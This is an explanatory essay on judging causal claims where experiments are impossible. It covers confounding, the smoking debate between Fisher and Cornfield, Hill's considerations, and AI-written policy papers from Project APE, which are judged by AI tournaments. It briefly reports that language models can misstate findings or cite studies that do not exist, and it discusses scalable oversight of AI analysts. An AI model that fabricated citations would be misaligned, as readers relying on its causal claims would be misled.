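# Checking AI causal claims in sciences that cannot run the experiment

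## Causal claims and what an experiment would settle

A causal claim is a statement about what would differ if something changed, such as "this drug lowers the risk of death" or "higher interest rates raise unemployment". Both examples go beyond stating that two things tend to occur together. People who took the drug may have died less often for unrelated reasons, and anyone acting on the claim needs to know whether that is so.

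The most direct test of a causal claim is an experiment in which a researcher assigns the supposed cause at random. Epidemiologists often cannot run one. Macroeconomists, ecologists and historians usually have even less opportunity to, as do climate scientists who work on attribution, the study of how far human emissions changed a particular weather event. These researchers rely on observational data, which are records of what happened where no researcher assigned the supposed cause. AI systems now work from the same records. An AI analyst, a language-model agent that takes a dataset and a question and carries out the whole analysis, can produce a causal claim that nobody can test by experiment, and a person then has to decide whether to believe it.

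### Potential outcomes and the average effect

Statisticians commonly define a causal effect in terms of potential outcomes. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace the idea to Jerzy Neyman, who introduced it in 1923 for randomised experiments, and to Donald Rubin, who extended it to observational studies in 1974. For one person and one drug, Y(1) is what happens if she takes the drug and Y(0) is what happens if she does not. The effect of the drug on her is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of these outcomes ever occurs, and the other is a counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the supposed cause been absent or different.

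A pupil can spend a given year on a new arithmetic programme or on the standard one, but nobody will ever see the score she would have got on the other. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Anyone can flick a light switch and compare the two outcomes, but the comparison shows the switch's effect only if we assume that the room otherwise stays the same from one moment to the next. An observer who had already seen the light flicker by itself would have reason to doubt that. Laboratory scientists make a similar assumption when they prepare two samples to be alike, but it is much harder to justify for an economy in two successive years.

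Where the units differ, researchers estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit. The average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over a population. Because this equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], researchers can estimate the two means from different groups of people. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on whether the groups are comparable.

### A useless treatment that looks effective

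Suppose 1,000 people have healthy habits and another 1,000 don't. Over some period, 5% of the first group and 20% of the second die. A treatment that has no effect comes on the market. People with healthy habits are keener on treatments, so 800 of them take it, compared with 200 of the others.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy habits | 40 deaths among 800 (5%) | 10 deaths among 200 (5%) |
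| Other habits | 40 deaths among 200 (20%) | 160 deaths among 800 (20%) |
| Everyone | 80 deaths among 1,000 (8%) | 170 deaths among 1,000 (17%) |

Someone who looks only at the bottom row sees a treatment that cuts deaths by more than half. Lifestyle is a confounder here, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so can create an association without an effect. Holland writes the error out for the case where the effect is the same for everyone:

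observed gap = true effect + (death rate the treated would have had anyway − death rate of the untreated)

In the example this is −9 = 0 + (8 − 17), in percentage points. The whole gap sits in the bracket.

Adjustment removes it by comparing like with like. An analyst takes the difference between treated and untreated within each lifestyle group, then averages these differences using each group's share of the population:

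0.5 × (5% − 5%) + 0.5 × (20% − 20%) = 0

Analysts who have forty such factors instead of one use regression, matching or weighting, but they are after the same comparison.

Random assignment would have led to the same conclusion in a different way. If a coin decides who takes the treatment, each arm of the trial will have about 500 people from each lifestyle group, and so about 25 + 100 = 125 deaths, or 12.5%. Chance would leave a gap of a percentage point or two between the arms in any single trial of this size, far less than nine. The researchers don't need to know that lifestyle matters, because random assignment balances the factors they never thought of as well as those they measured.

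Now suppose no one recorded lifestyle, so the analyst has only the bottom row of the table, with 80 deaths among the treated and 170 among the untreated. A treatment that really lowered the death rate from 17% to 8%, in two groups that were otherwise alike, would produce the same four numbers. The equation above would then be −9 = −9 + 0. No calculation from these numbers can tell the two cases apart. A larger sample would not help, because even two million people would only give a very precise estimate of the same misleading gap.

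Even with lifestyle on record, "does it work?" can have several correct answers. If the treatment in the example instead prevented every death among people with healthy habits and still did nothing for the others, it would lower mortality by 2.5 points over the whole population. The reduction would be 4 points among those who took it, because 80% of them have healthy habits, and would have been 1 point among those who did not, had they taken it. Each of these is a different estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. Two analysts who don't state their estimands can disagree without either having made a mistake.

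The Coronary Drug Project, a trial that enrolled 8,341 men with a previous heart attack between 1966 and 1969, provides a real example of the useless treatment. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, studied the 2,787 men who received a placebo. Men who took at least 80% of their placebo survived more often than men who took less. The placebo presumably did not save them, so the gap had to come from differences between the men. In 1980 the trial's analysts adjusted for many recorded risk factors, but the gap remained. Some researchers took this as proof that adjusting for such differences is generally impossible.

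In 2016 Murray and Hernán repeated the analysis with newer methods and included factors that the trial's clinicians had measured during follow-up. The gap in five-year survival fell from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 7.0. The main estimate in their 2018 analysis was 0.01 points, but its interval, from −12.2 to 13.2, still included the original gap. Rich records and a suitable method can therefore remove confounding. But the 1980 team also had many recorded factors, used them competently by the standards of the day, and failed to remove it. People could recognize that failure because they already knew roughly what the right answer was, which they would not have known for an active drug.

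The same pattern appears in other studies. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites several in which people who took placebo faithfully had less cardiovascular disease and lower mortality. It notes that researchers had suggested explanations, such as fewer illnesses or less risky behaviour, but had not shown that these account for the pattern. The comparison between randomly assigned groups in the Coronary Drug Project needed no such explanation. Five-year mortality was 20.9% among men assigned to placebo, 20.0% among those assigned to the drug clofibrate and 21.2% among those assigned to niacin.

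### Two models that fit the same data

An unrecorded confounder is one way in which data can leave a causal question open. The direction of the effect can be open too. Take two quantities X and Y, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Here are two models:

- X causes Y: Y = 0.5X + noise, where the noise has variance 0.75 and is independent of X.
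- Y causes X: X = 0.5Y + noise, where the noise has variance 0.75 and is independent of Y.

Both models produce the same joint distribution, so an analyst would get the same scatter plots, regressions and predictions from either. They differ when someone intervenes to set X to 2. If X causes Y, the average of Y moves to 1, but if Y causes X, it stays at 0, because changing an effect does not change its cause. A hidden common cause could also produce the correlation of 0.5, and setting X would again leave Y unchanged. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) gives the general formula for this reversal. *Interventional Score Geometry for Causal Inference* (Eslami, 2026) describes two models with identical data in which raising X by one unit changes Y by 0.8 in one and has no effect on Y in the other.

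The usual notation separates the two kinds of question. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where X happened to be x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets X to x. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues build on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of seeing, doing and imagining, where imagining covers what would have happened in a case whose outcome has already occurred. They also proved that the example with X and Y is typical. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that, for almost all causal models, observational data underdetermine the effects of interventions.

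Extra assumptions can help determine which variable causes the other. If the relationship is curved and the noise is additive, or if the relationship is straight and the noise is not normally distributed, usually only one direction fits. Mooij and colleagues tested such methods on 100 real pairs, such as altitude and temperature, whose causal direction they knew from background knowledge. One of the best methods got 63% right, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. They assumed there was no confounding, and they do not claim that their methods can tell a causal effect from a confounded one. They note that in epidemiology and economics, the direction is often clear in advance and confounding is the harder problem.

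### Causal diagrams and identifying assumptions

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point and draws an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may directly affect the second. The arrows must not form a loop. The data do not supply the arrows, so someone has to decide where they go. In the worked example, arrows run from lifestyle to treatment, from lifestyle to death, and from treatment to death, which is the effect in question. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it means that the first variable has no direct effect on the second.

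An analyst can use a diagram to work out what to adjust for by looking for backdoor paths, which are routes from treatment to outcome that begin with an arrow pointing into the treatment. The only one here is treatment ← lifestyle → death. Under the rule Wang and colleagues describe, the analyst adjusts for a set of variables that blocks every backdoor path and contains nothing the treatment affects.

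The second half of the rule is easy to get wrong. If a drug saves lives by lowering blood pressure, an analyst who compares only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment removes the effect she is trying to measure. Selecting cases by a common effect causes a different error, because it can make unrelated causes look related. Mooij and colleagues describe a mechanic who sees only cars that will not start. Across all cars, a flat battery and a broken starter are unrelated, but among the cars he sees, finding that the battery is fine makes a broken starter much more likely. A researcher whose records cover only hospital patients has much the same problem. So a long list of control variables, whether a person or an AI analyst chose them, is not by itself evidence that the estimate is good, and some of them may have made it worse.

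If a causal diagram implies that two variables are unrelated once a third is held constant, but they turn out to be related in the data, something in the diagram is wrong. However, different diagrams can have the same implications of this kind. A → B → C and A ← B → C both imply that A and C are unrelated among cases with the same B, but changing A would affect C only in the first diagram.

The rest must come from identifying assumptions, which let an analyst compute a causal effect from observational data but cannot be fully tested with that data. The adjustment above needs several. First, no unrecorded confounder may remain once lifestyle is taken into account. Second, every group must include both treated and untreated people. If all 1,000 people with healthy habits had taken the treatment, the table would have had no untreated people to compare them with. An analyst can largely check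 this assumption in the records, which is unusual for an identifying assumption. Third, the treatment must mean one definite thing. Wang and colleagues cite obesity as a "treatment" for heart disease that fails this requirement. People can lose weight by exercise, by surgery or by falling ill, and there is no reason to expect the same effect on the heart. Finally, one person's treatment must not change another's outcome.

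Analysts have tools that make these assumptions easier to defend. In target trial emulation, they write down the trial they would have liked to run and copy its design as closely as the records allow. In sensitivity analysis, they compute how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain away a result. Neither tool can rule out such a confounder. Judging whether one exists takes knowledge of the subject, for instance that people who look after themselves also tend to take their pills.

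### What an experiment leaves open

A randomised trial is a good way to answer a narrow question. The Coronary Drug Project admitted only men aged 30 to 64 who had a documented heart attack, had no other chronic illness that could interfere, and had taken at least 80% of their pills in a two-month trial period. It followed them for five years. Applying its results to women, to the very old or over twenty years requires an assumption, which is reasonable in some cases.

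A small experiment may also fail to show what a treatment would do at full scale. A person has just two potential outcomes only if nobody else's treatment affects her. Otherwise she has one for every possible pattern of treatment across the population. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that there are 2^N such patterns for N people, which is over a million for 20 people. Vaccination is the standard example, because an unvaccinated person is safer when her neighbours are vaccinated. A trial of a job-training scheme with a few hundred places may show that trainees find work sooner, but still be a poor guide to enrolling every unemployed person in the country, because they would all compete for the same vacancies. This difficulty often arises in macroeconomics, where many questions are about the whole country.

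Trials also can't show how a treatment affects each individual. In the randomised version of the example, 12.5% die in each arm. That result fits a treatment that does nothing equally as well as one that saves everyone who would otherwise have died and kills the same number of other people. Telling these apart would require both potential outcomes for the same person, and Wang and colleagues stress that no randomised experiment can recover how the two outcomes are paired. They borrow an example to show how far an effect in general can differ from an effect in one instance. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, you say heads, and you lose. Calling heads instead of tails has no effect on winnings on average, but on that toss it cost you $10,000. Historians who ask what caused a particular war are asking about an effect in one instance, and would still have that question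 even if they could run experiments on other wars.

### Outcome checks, process checks and who is checking

There are two broad ways to check a causal claim. An outcome check compares the claim with what later or elsewhere turned out to be true. The clearest example is a randomised trial of a drug that looked good in observational data. A process check examines the data, code, assumptions and reasoning behind the claim, without knowing whether the claim is true. Peer review is mostly process checking. When there is no experiment, a field has to rely more on process checks, along with whatever weaker outcome checks it can find.

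This matters more when the reviewer knows less than the author. In the worked example, the trial showed that the treatment was useless even though nobody involved had thought of lifestyle. A reviewer of that trial has to confirm that the assignment was really random and the count of deaths complete, which she can do while knowing less medicine than the people who proposed the treatment. A reviewer of the observational analysis has to think of lifestyle, see that it is missing and judge whether its effect could be large enough to matter. If she and the author are both epidemiologists, she has a fair chance of doing so. If the author is an AI analyst that draws on far more literature than she has read and can give a fluent reason for every variable it left out, she may be unable to tell a harmless omission from one that would overturn the result.

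Checking a causal claim is often easier than producing one. An AI analyst can list confounders that a human reviewer would have missed, and anyone who reruns the code can catch some errors, such as a miscounted table. These advantages help less with checking the assumption that no confounder remains, because the AI that made the claim also supplied the list of possible confounders.

AI safety researchers study a general form of this problem as scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems on work that people could not judge unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports an early experiment in which people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY, a reading test they took under time pressure. They did substantially better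 than the assistant did alone, and better than they did without it. The result is encouraging, but the experimenters could measure the improvement only because both tests have answer keys. There is no answer key for the effect of an interest-rate rise in one country in one year.

Results on process checks have a similar limit. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) recounts that, in mathematics, supervising the intermediate steps of an AI system's reasoning can work better than supervising only its final answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) links that success to steps whose answers can be verified individually, which open-ended work often lacks. Almost every adjusted analysis includes the step "No unrecorded factor affects both treatment and death," which cannot be verified this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes it as unclear whether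 the main oversight proposals work for hard-to-supervise research tasks. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no known documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

Experiments would help even if they covered only a few of the claims. Suppose an AI analyst makes a thousand causal claims and researchers can run trials on a random fifty. If the trials contradict ten, a reader can reasonably expect about 20% of the rest to be wrong, without following the reasoning behind any of them. If no trial is possible for any of the thousand, the reader has to estimate the error rate from claims of some other kind, and then argue that the analyst is about as accurate on these.

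## Impossible, unethical and unrepeatable experiments

Researchers may lack the experiment they need because it would be unethical, because no second copy of the thing they are studying exists, because the event is over, or because the only version anyone can run is too small. Different checks remain possible in each case.

Forcing people to smoke is the usual example of an experiment that would be wrong to run. Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, described a trial that would have settled whether smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers would pick teenagers at random, ban a thousand from ever smoking and force another thousand to smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day. Researchers can instead expose animals to smoke, follow people who quit, or offer a random half of a group of smokers help with quitting. They can also use genetic variants, which parents pass to children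 more or less at random. If a variant makes people smoke more and affects the lungs in no other way, extra lung cancer among its carriers is evidence that smoking causes the disease. The identifying assumption, that the variant affects the lungs only through smoking, can fail. According to *The Gap of Health Inequalities Amongst Lung Cancer Patients*, variants in one region of chromosome 15 raise both nicotine dependence and susceptibility to lung cancer. They might raise cancer risk only by making people smoke more, or they might also harm the lungs directly.

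Other experiments are impossible regardless of ethics. There is no second Earth without industrial emissions, and no spare national economy in which to hold interest rates steady. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) give the example of moving tectonic plates, which cause earthquakes but which nobody can control, and object to colleagues who would limit causal questions to things people can change. Researchers can instead test parts of the system in a laboratory, compare countries or periods that differ, or build a model of the whole system and run it with and without the supposed cause, though the model must also be checked.

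A war or a particular heatwave happened once, and nobody can start it again with one thing changed. This limits researchers less when they can compare many people within the event, which they cannot do when studying why a war broke out. The medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, called the cancers among nickel refiners in South Wales a "unique event" because he knew of no parallel investigation. But the refinery had about a thousand workers and pensioners to compare. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of them died of lung cancer, against about one expected at national rates, and eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, against less than one expected. The excess was entirely among men in the chemical processes, and men who joined after the refinery changed its methods in 1923 showed none. Although nobody had identified the harmful agent, Hill doubted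 that anyone would hesitate to accept the hazard.

The practical obstacle is common in ecology. An ecologist can fertilise a few square metres of grassland for three summers and measure what grows. This is an outcome check, but on a smaller claim than one about a river basin over fifty years, because it leaves out animals that move between plots, slow changes in the soil and rare droughts. Repeating the experiment at several sizes and durations shows whether the effect changes with scale, but researchers must still extrapolate to sizes nobody has tried.

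### General claims and single events

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, and "smoking caused this man's lung cancer" is a claim about one event. Hill put the lung cancer death rate of cigarette smokers at nine to ten times that of non-smokers. Suppose the ratio is ten and the whole difference is causal. Then for every 10 lung cancer deaths among non-smokers, there are 100 in an equally large group of smokers, and 90 of them are additional. The records don't show whether a particular man is among the 90. Smoking may also have hastened some of the other 10 deaths.

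The smaller the ratio, the less certain it is that smoking caused any one death, even if smoking certainly causes such deaths in general. Hill put the ratio for coronary thrombosis at no more than two, so even if smoking caused the whole difference, only about half of smokers' deaths from the disease would be additional. The chance that smoking caused a particular one of those deaths would then be about even.

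Good evidence that greenhouse gases make heatwaves more frequent does not establish that a certain history of emissions caused a particular heatwave, which might have happened anyway. Climate researchers therefore also estimate the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the event would not have happened without the cause. Single cases are also poor evidence against general claims. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) lists the 1950s argument that most smokers never develop lung cancer, which shows only that smoking does not always cause it.

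### Fisher's genetic objection

In 1950, five studies published within nine months linked cigarettes to lung cancer in men (Thun, *When truth is unwelcome*). All five compared the smoking histories of lung cancer patients with those of other people. Fisher, who had pioneered random assignment in agricultural research, accepted that the association was real but saw two possible explanations other than smoking causing cancer. The long irritation that precedes a tumour might lead people to smoke, or some people's genes might dispose them both to smoke and to develop cancer. He thought the genetic explanation more likely.

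Fisher had evidence for part of this. His pamphlet *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959) reprints letters in which he reported on German male twins. Smoking habits differed distinctly in 12 of 51 identical pairs and in 16 of 31 non-identical pairs. When a critic suggested that identical twins copy each other more, Fisher replied with a second set of 53 identical pairs. Habits differed in 4 of the 27 pairs separated at or soon after birth and in 5 of the 26 raised together. Later work supports him on this point. *Genetic Influences on Smoking Behavior and Nicotine Dependence* puts the average heritability of smoking in twin studies at 0.53, so genetic differences account for about half of the variation.

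Heavy smokers had more lung cancer than light smokers, and Burney (1959), then the US Surgeon General, reported that people who quit had less, especially after a decade or more. This evidence persuaded many others, but Fisher argued that neither fact was independent support for the claim that smoking causes cancer. Genes that produce heavy smokers could also produce more cancer, and people who manage to quit may have different genes from those who don't. Such differences could explain why quitters had less cancer than smokers, but they explain the timing less well, because a person's genes do not change in the ten years after quitting.

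The most awkward fact he raised was that, in the first British study, fewer of the cancer patients than of the other patients said they inhaled. If smoke on the lining of the lungs causes the disease, the cancer patients should have been more likely to inhale.

### The reply by Cornfield and colleagues

In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, answered the objections one by one. Their best-known argument asks how strong a hidden factor would have to be. Suppose smoking has no effect, and a factor X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. If a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers have X, the ratio of their cancer rates is

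(1 + p₁(r − 1)) / (1 + p₀(r − 1))

This ratio cannot exceed r, and when X is more common among smokers, it cannot exceed p₁/p₀ either. To produce a ninefold difference, X must therefore raise the risk at least ninefold and be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If more than one non-smoker in nine has X, it cannot explain the difference, because more than 100% of smokers would need to have it. Zwahlen gives the ratio for heavy smokers as about 60, which lowers the limit to one non-smoker in sixty.

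If 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers carried a gene that multiplied the risk by ten, the ratio would be 6.4/3.7, or about 1.7, which is far short of ninefold. A factor that only just met both ninefold conditions would still give at most 4.8, because the two limits cannot be reached together. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, credits Ding and VanderWeele with sharpening the bound in this way.

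The argument does not prove that X is absent. In a commentary that the statistician Milo Schield reproduces, Vandenbroucke says that such a confounder could exist but that likely candidates are hard to find. The argument is also much less useful when the association is weak. In the earlier example of the useless treatment, the untreated died 2.1 times as often as the treated. Poor habits quadrupled the risk of death and were four times as common among the untreated, which was easily enough to explain the difference.

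Trends over time also counted against the genetic theory. Lung cancer had risen steeply within a few decades, and the genes of a population do not change that fast. Vandenbroucke and colleagues say that the rejection of Fisher's theory depended on this, although trends are normally very weak evidence of a cause. But Fisher thought that better diagnosis and the growth of cities might account for the rise, and that genes explained only the gap in lung cancer between smokers and non-smokers. The trends fully undermine his theory only when combined with the bound, which makes a genetic explanation of that gap very hard to sustain.

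He also pointed out that smoking had recently increased much more among women, while lung cancer was rising faster among men. The delay between smoking and cancer explains this. *The Biology of Cancer* (Peto, 1976), a review of a later sceptic's book, gives the standard account, in which lung cancer incidence rises with the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person started smoking. Forty years of smoking would then carry at least sixteen times the risk of twenty years. Men took up cigarettes in large numbers around the First World War and women some thirty years later, so most of the women's cancers had yet to appear.

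Later direct tests of the genetic theory added less evidence than one might expect. *Genetic component of lung cancer* followed 47 smokers whose identical twins had also smoked and had died of lung cancer. None died of the disease in 300 person-years of follow-up, but the group was so small that the result was compatible with up to four times the expected rate.

### Hill's considerations and the evidence that counted

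Hill's 1965 lecture set out nine things to consider before moving from an association to a cause.

| Consideration | What it asks | An example from Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How many times higher is the rate among the exposed? | Lung cancer deaths are 9 to 10 times as frequent in cigarette smokers |
| Consistency | Do different people, places and methods agree? | 29 retrospective and 7 prospective inquiries link smoking to lung cancer |
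| Specificity | Is the excess limited to certain people and diseases? | Nickel refiners had excess cancer only of the lung and nose |
| Temporality | Which came first? | A diet may lead to a disease, or early disease may change the diet |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more disease? | Yearly lung cancer deaths per 1,000 doctors: 0.07 in non-smokers, 0.57, 1.39 and 2.27 as daily cigarettes increase |
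| Plausibility | Does current biology offer a mechanism? | It offered none when Percival Pott linked soot to cancer in chimney sweeps |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit what else is known of the disease? | Smoking and lung cancer rose over the same generation |
| Experiment | Does removing the cause reduce the effect? | People stop smoking |
| Analogy | Has something similar had a similar effect? | After thalidomide, slighter evidence would do against another drug in pregnancy |

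Hill meant his nine viewpoints to help people ask whether any other explanation was as likely as causation. He wrote that none of them could be decisive and none was required, and he did not intend them as a scoring system.

*Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) compares how expert committees used five similar criteria in 1964 and 1982 to reach six verdicts on cancers of the lung, larynx, oesophagus and bladder. Strength and coherence seemed to matter most, and studies of human tissue were available in every case the committees judged causal. The number of agreeing studies mattered less. In 1982 the committee declined to call smoking a cause of bladder cancer, although 16 of 18 studies supported that conclusion. Animal experiments hardly counted. By 1964, ten attempts to produce tumours by applying tobacco tar to animals' airways had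 given negative or uncertain results.

Smoking has since turned out to cause all four cancers, so the three positive verdicts were right and the three negative ones, two on bladder cancer and one on oesophageal cancer, missed real effects. Because the record includes no false effects, it cannot show how often such committees would accept one.

### What would have persuaded people sooner

An AI analyst could have derived Cornfield's bound in 1950, since the algebra needs little more than an estimate of the risk ratio. The bound would have been useful because a reader can check the argument while knowing far less than its author. Anyone who proposes a hidden factor has to show how common it is among smokers and non-smokers, and simple arithmetic then rules out most candidates.

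Running more analyses of the same kind would have helped much less. Fisher dismissed nineteen agreeing studies as "mere repetitions", and Hill partly shared the worry. Hill described a study that asks patients admitted for ulcer or hernia operations about recent domestic crises. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he may put off a hernia operation, so the study could link crises to ulcers even if they don't cause them. Repeating the study exactly would reproduce this bias, as would running a thousand AI analyses of the same records.

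The analyst would have done better to find a question on which the theories disagreed and have someone collect the data. Fisher had named one such question when he complained that a survey answered by about 40,000 British doctors had no question about inhaling. By 1964, Parascandola and colleagues report, almost every study with adequate data had found that lung cancer risk rose with inhalation. This removed Fisher's best objection but did not refute the genetic theory, because genes might also dispose people to inhale. Other evidence could not have been collected any faster. The 1964 committee drew on 1,833 lung cancer deaths in seven studies that had followed people over time.

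Better evidence might still not have been enough. Cornfield and colleagues thought people would have considered the case beyond dispute if it had concerned a new product without a large industry behind it. Hill would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence but wanted very strong evidence before making people stop smoking. For the 1964 committee, the Surgeon General chose ten scientists who had taken no public position, from a list on which the tobacco industry and others could veto names. A correct claim from an AI system would have faced the same industry and high standard of evidence, and would have needed examiners whom both sides accepted.

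### The five fields compared

Most fields face more than one obstacle. Climate attribution, for example, lacks both a second Earth and a second occurrence of the event.

| Field | Usual reason the experiment is missing | Partial experiments that exist | Main substitute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology | Assigning a harmful exposure is unethical, and the disease may take decades | Trials of treatments and of help with quitting; animal studies | Ruling out rival explanations with different kinds of evidence |
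| Macroeconomics | There is no spare national economy | Trials with households or firms; laboratory games | Policy changes that did not respond to the state of the economy |
| Ecology | Experiments are smaller and shorter than the claim | Experiments on plots, in ponds and in some whole lakes | Comparison across sites, scales and methods of analysis |
| Climate attribution | There is no second Earth, and the event happened once | Laboratory measurements of how gases absorb heat | Simulations with and without human emissions, tested against observations |
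| History | The event happened once | None for the event; some on general patterns of behaviour | Process tracing, the search for evidence of each step that rival accounts imply |

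## What AI systems now produce from observational data

An AI system can arrive at a causal claim in three ways. It can repeat a published finding, analyse a dataset itself, or propose an untested hypothesis or mechanism. All three can produce the same sentence, such as "raising the minimum wage reduces teenage employment", but a reader would have different grounds for believing it in each case.

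When a language model repeats a published finding, it adds no evidence beyond what the original study contains, and it may misstate the result or cite a study that does not exist. Five models that give the same answer provide little more support than one, because they were trained on much the same literature. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models were unreliable at estimating the size of causal effects unless they worked from a fitted statistical model.

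A new analysis by an AI system adds evidence, but how much depends on the data and the identifying assumptions, as it would for a human analyst. Anyone can rerun the code to check whether the numbers follow from the data, but that does not test the assumptions.

A new hypothesis or mechanism provides no evidence until someone tests it, though it can help researchers decide where to look. People often treat a good explanation as mild support for a result, and plausibility is one of Hill's nine considerations. That support is weaker when explanations take almost no effort to produce. Penn State describes a project in which researchers used the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to write four papers about each of 95 financial signals found by data mining, 380 papers in all. Each paper gave a different hypothesis and theoretical justification. The four papers on a signal explain the same numbers,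 so someone who reads only one has no reason to find the signal more credible because it comes with a theory.

### How Project APE writes a paper

A complete AI-written paper usually contains all three kinds of claim: a literature review written from recall, a new analysis, and a proposed mechanism. Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab, has produced many such papers. The project exists because governments never rigorously evaluate most of their policies.

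The process starts with a policy question. In February 2026 David Yanagizawa-Drott, the professor who launched the APE project, said that each paper still needed some human input at the start. Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) examined the project's files and found that a user had chosen the policy area, the method, modern or historical data, and the appetite for risk. Within these limits the system searches for natural experiments, which are events or policy changes that affected some people but not other, similar people. Other AI models then rank its ideas. *HLER* (2026), which presents a rival system that keeps people involved, criticizes APE's approach for invented hypotheses and limited feasibility checks.

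Next, the system downloads data from public sources, such as government records and surveys. Nobody collects data by hand for a particular paper. If the data for a question are unavailable, the system is supposed to switch to another question instead of making up data.

It then chooses a research design and writes the code for the analysis, mostly in the statistical language R. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, studied 912 of the papers and found that 74% used difference-in-differences as their main design, compared with 24% of a set of published papers. In this design, an analyst compares the change in a group that a policy affected with the change in a group that it did not. Suppose employment rises from 60% to 66% in a state that introduces a job subsidy, and from 70% to 73% in a neighbouring state that does not. The estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. The identifying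 assumption is that employment would have changed by the same amount in both states without the subsidy. The error has the same form as in Holland's equation:

estimate = true effect + (change the first state would have had anyway − change in the second state)

If employment in the first state would have risen by 5 points without the subsidy, compared with 3 in the second state, then the subsidy added only 1 point. The other 2 points of the 3-point estimate come from the difference between the states' trends. An analyst can check whether employment in the two states moved together in earlier years. If it did, the assumption that it would have kept doing so without the subsidy is more credible, but something else may have happened in the first state in the same year.

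After the analysis, the system writes the manuscript and sends it through AI review. According to a summary of Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, the review has six stages: an advisor's review, a check of any theory, a check of the figures and tables, a prose review, referee reports, and revision. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs the whole process and calls on eleven other models from seven providers to rank ideas, review papers and audit code. Automated scans look for fabricated data, and a replication test checks whether the code runs and reproduces the reported results. A paper that fails these checks starts the next stage with extra losses on its record.

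That stage is a tournament in which Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, compares two papers at a time and picks the better one. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because language models sometimes favour whichever text comes first. The tournament also includes 43 human-written papers published in 2025 and 2026, nine in the *American Economic Review* and 34 in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

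A rating system called TrueSkill turns the wins and losses into an estimate of each paper's quality, μ, and a measure of uncertainty, σ. It ranks papers by μ − 3σ, so few papers can reach the top on a couple of lucky wins. For example, a paper with μ = 28 and σ = 5 scores 13 and ranks below a paper with μ = 25 and σ = 2, which scores 19.

The project had 264 papers in its public repository on 12 February 2026 and had generated 1,000 by 13 April, when Zampa collected the data. That is about twelve new papers a day. If each took a full day to review, keeping up would have required about twelve referees working seven days a week.

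### What the tournament measures

In February, AI-generated papers won 3.5% of their matches against published ones. By Li's April study, they were winning about 17% (human-written papers won 82.9%). The AI papers may have improved, but the project had also changed its judge from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and a different judge can produce a different win rate for the same papers.

The larger problem is that an AI judge's preference does not measure truth, because the judge has no access to what a policy actually did. It compares two papers on identification strategy, novelty, policy relevance, execution and scope. Only identification and execution bear directly on whether the main claim is correct. Novelty may even count against it, since a surprising result is more likely to be wrong than an expected one with equally good evidence. The judge's instructions do reward credible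 designs with null results and penalise failed placebo tests, in which an analyst looks for an effect where none should exist. These checks are sensible, but they depend on what the paper discloses and how well the judge reads it, and AI reviewers are not always reliable.

Li tried to find out why the AI papers lose by scoring ideas and execution separately. For ideas, he summarized each paper's question, strategy and contribution in 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two language models trained on past publication decisions estimated the probability that each idea was "exceptional". The average was 47.1% for people's papers and 16.5% for AI papers, a gap of 2.23 standard deviations. For execution, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored the full papers from 1 to 5. People's papers averaged 4.38 and AI papers 3.84, a gap of 0.90 standard deviations. Li attributes about 71% of the overall gap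 to ideas. Only seven AI papers beat the median human paper on both scores.

These results depend heavily on what counts as a good idea. The models learned from the prestige of the journals that had published earlier work, and all 41 human papers in the comparison came from two prestigious journals. Both models rated people's ideas higher than AI ideas, but one gave AI ideas an average 31% chance of being exceptional and the other gave them 2%.

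Li found no significant difference between AI papers and published papers in their scores on robustness tests, which vary the method to see whether the result holds. The largest gap in execution, 1.43 standard deviations, was in how deeply a paper examined the mechanism behind its effect. Readers often take a long appendix of robustness tests as a sign of careful work, but an AI analyst can produce one for every paper, and all the tests may omit the same confounder. In the job subsidy example, estimates by county, by age group and with different control variables could all come out near 3 points with that confounder still missing.

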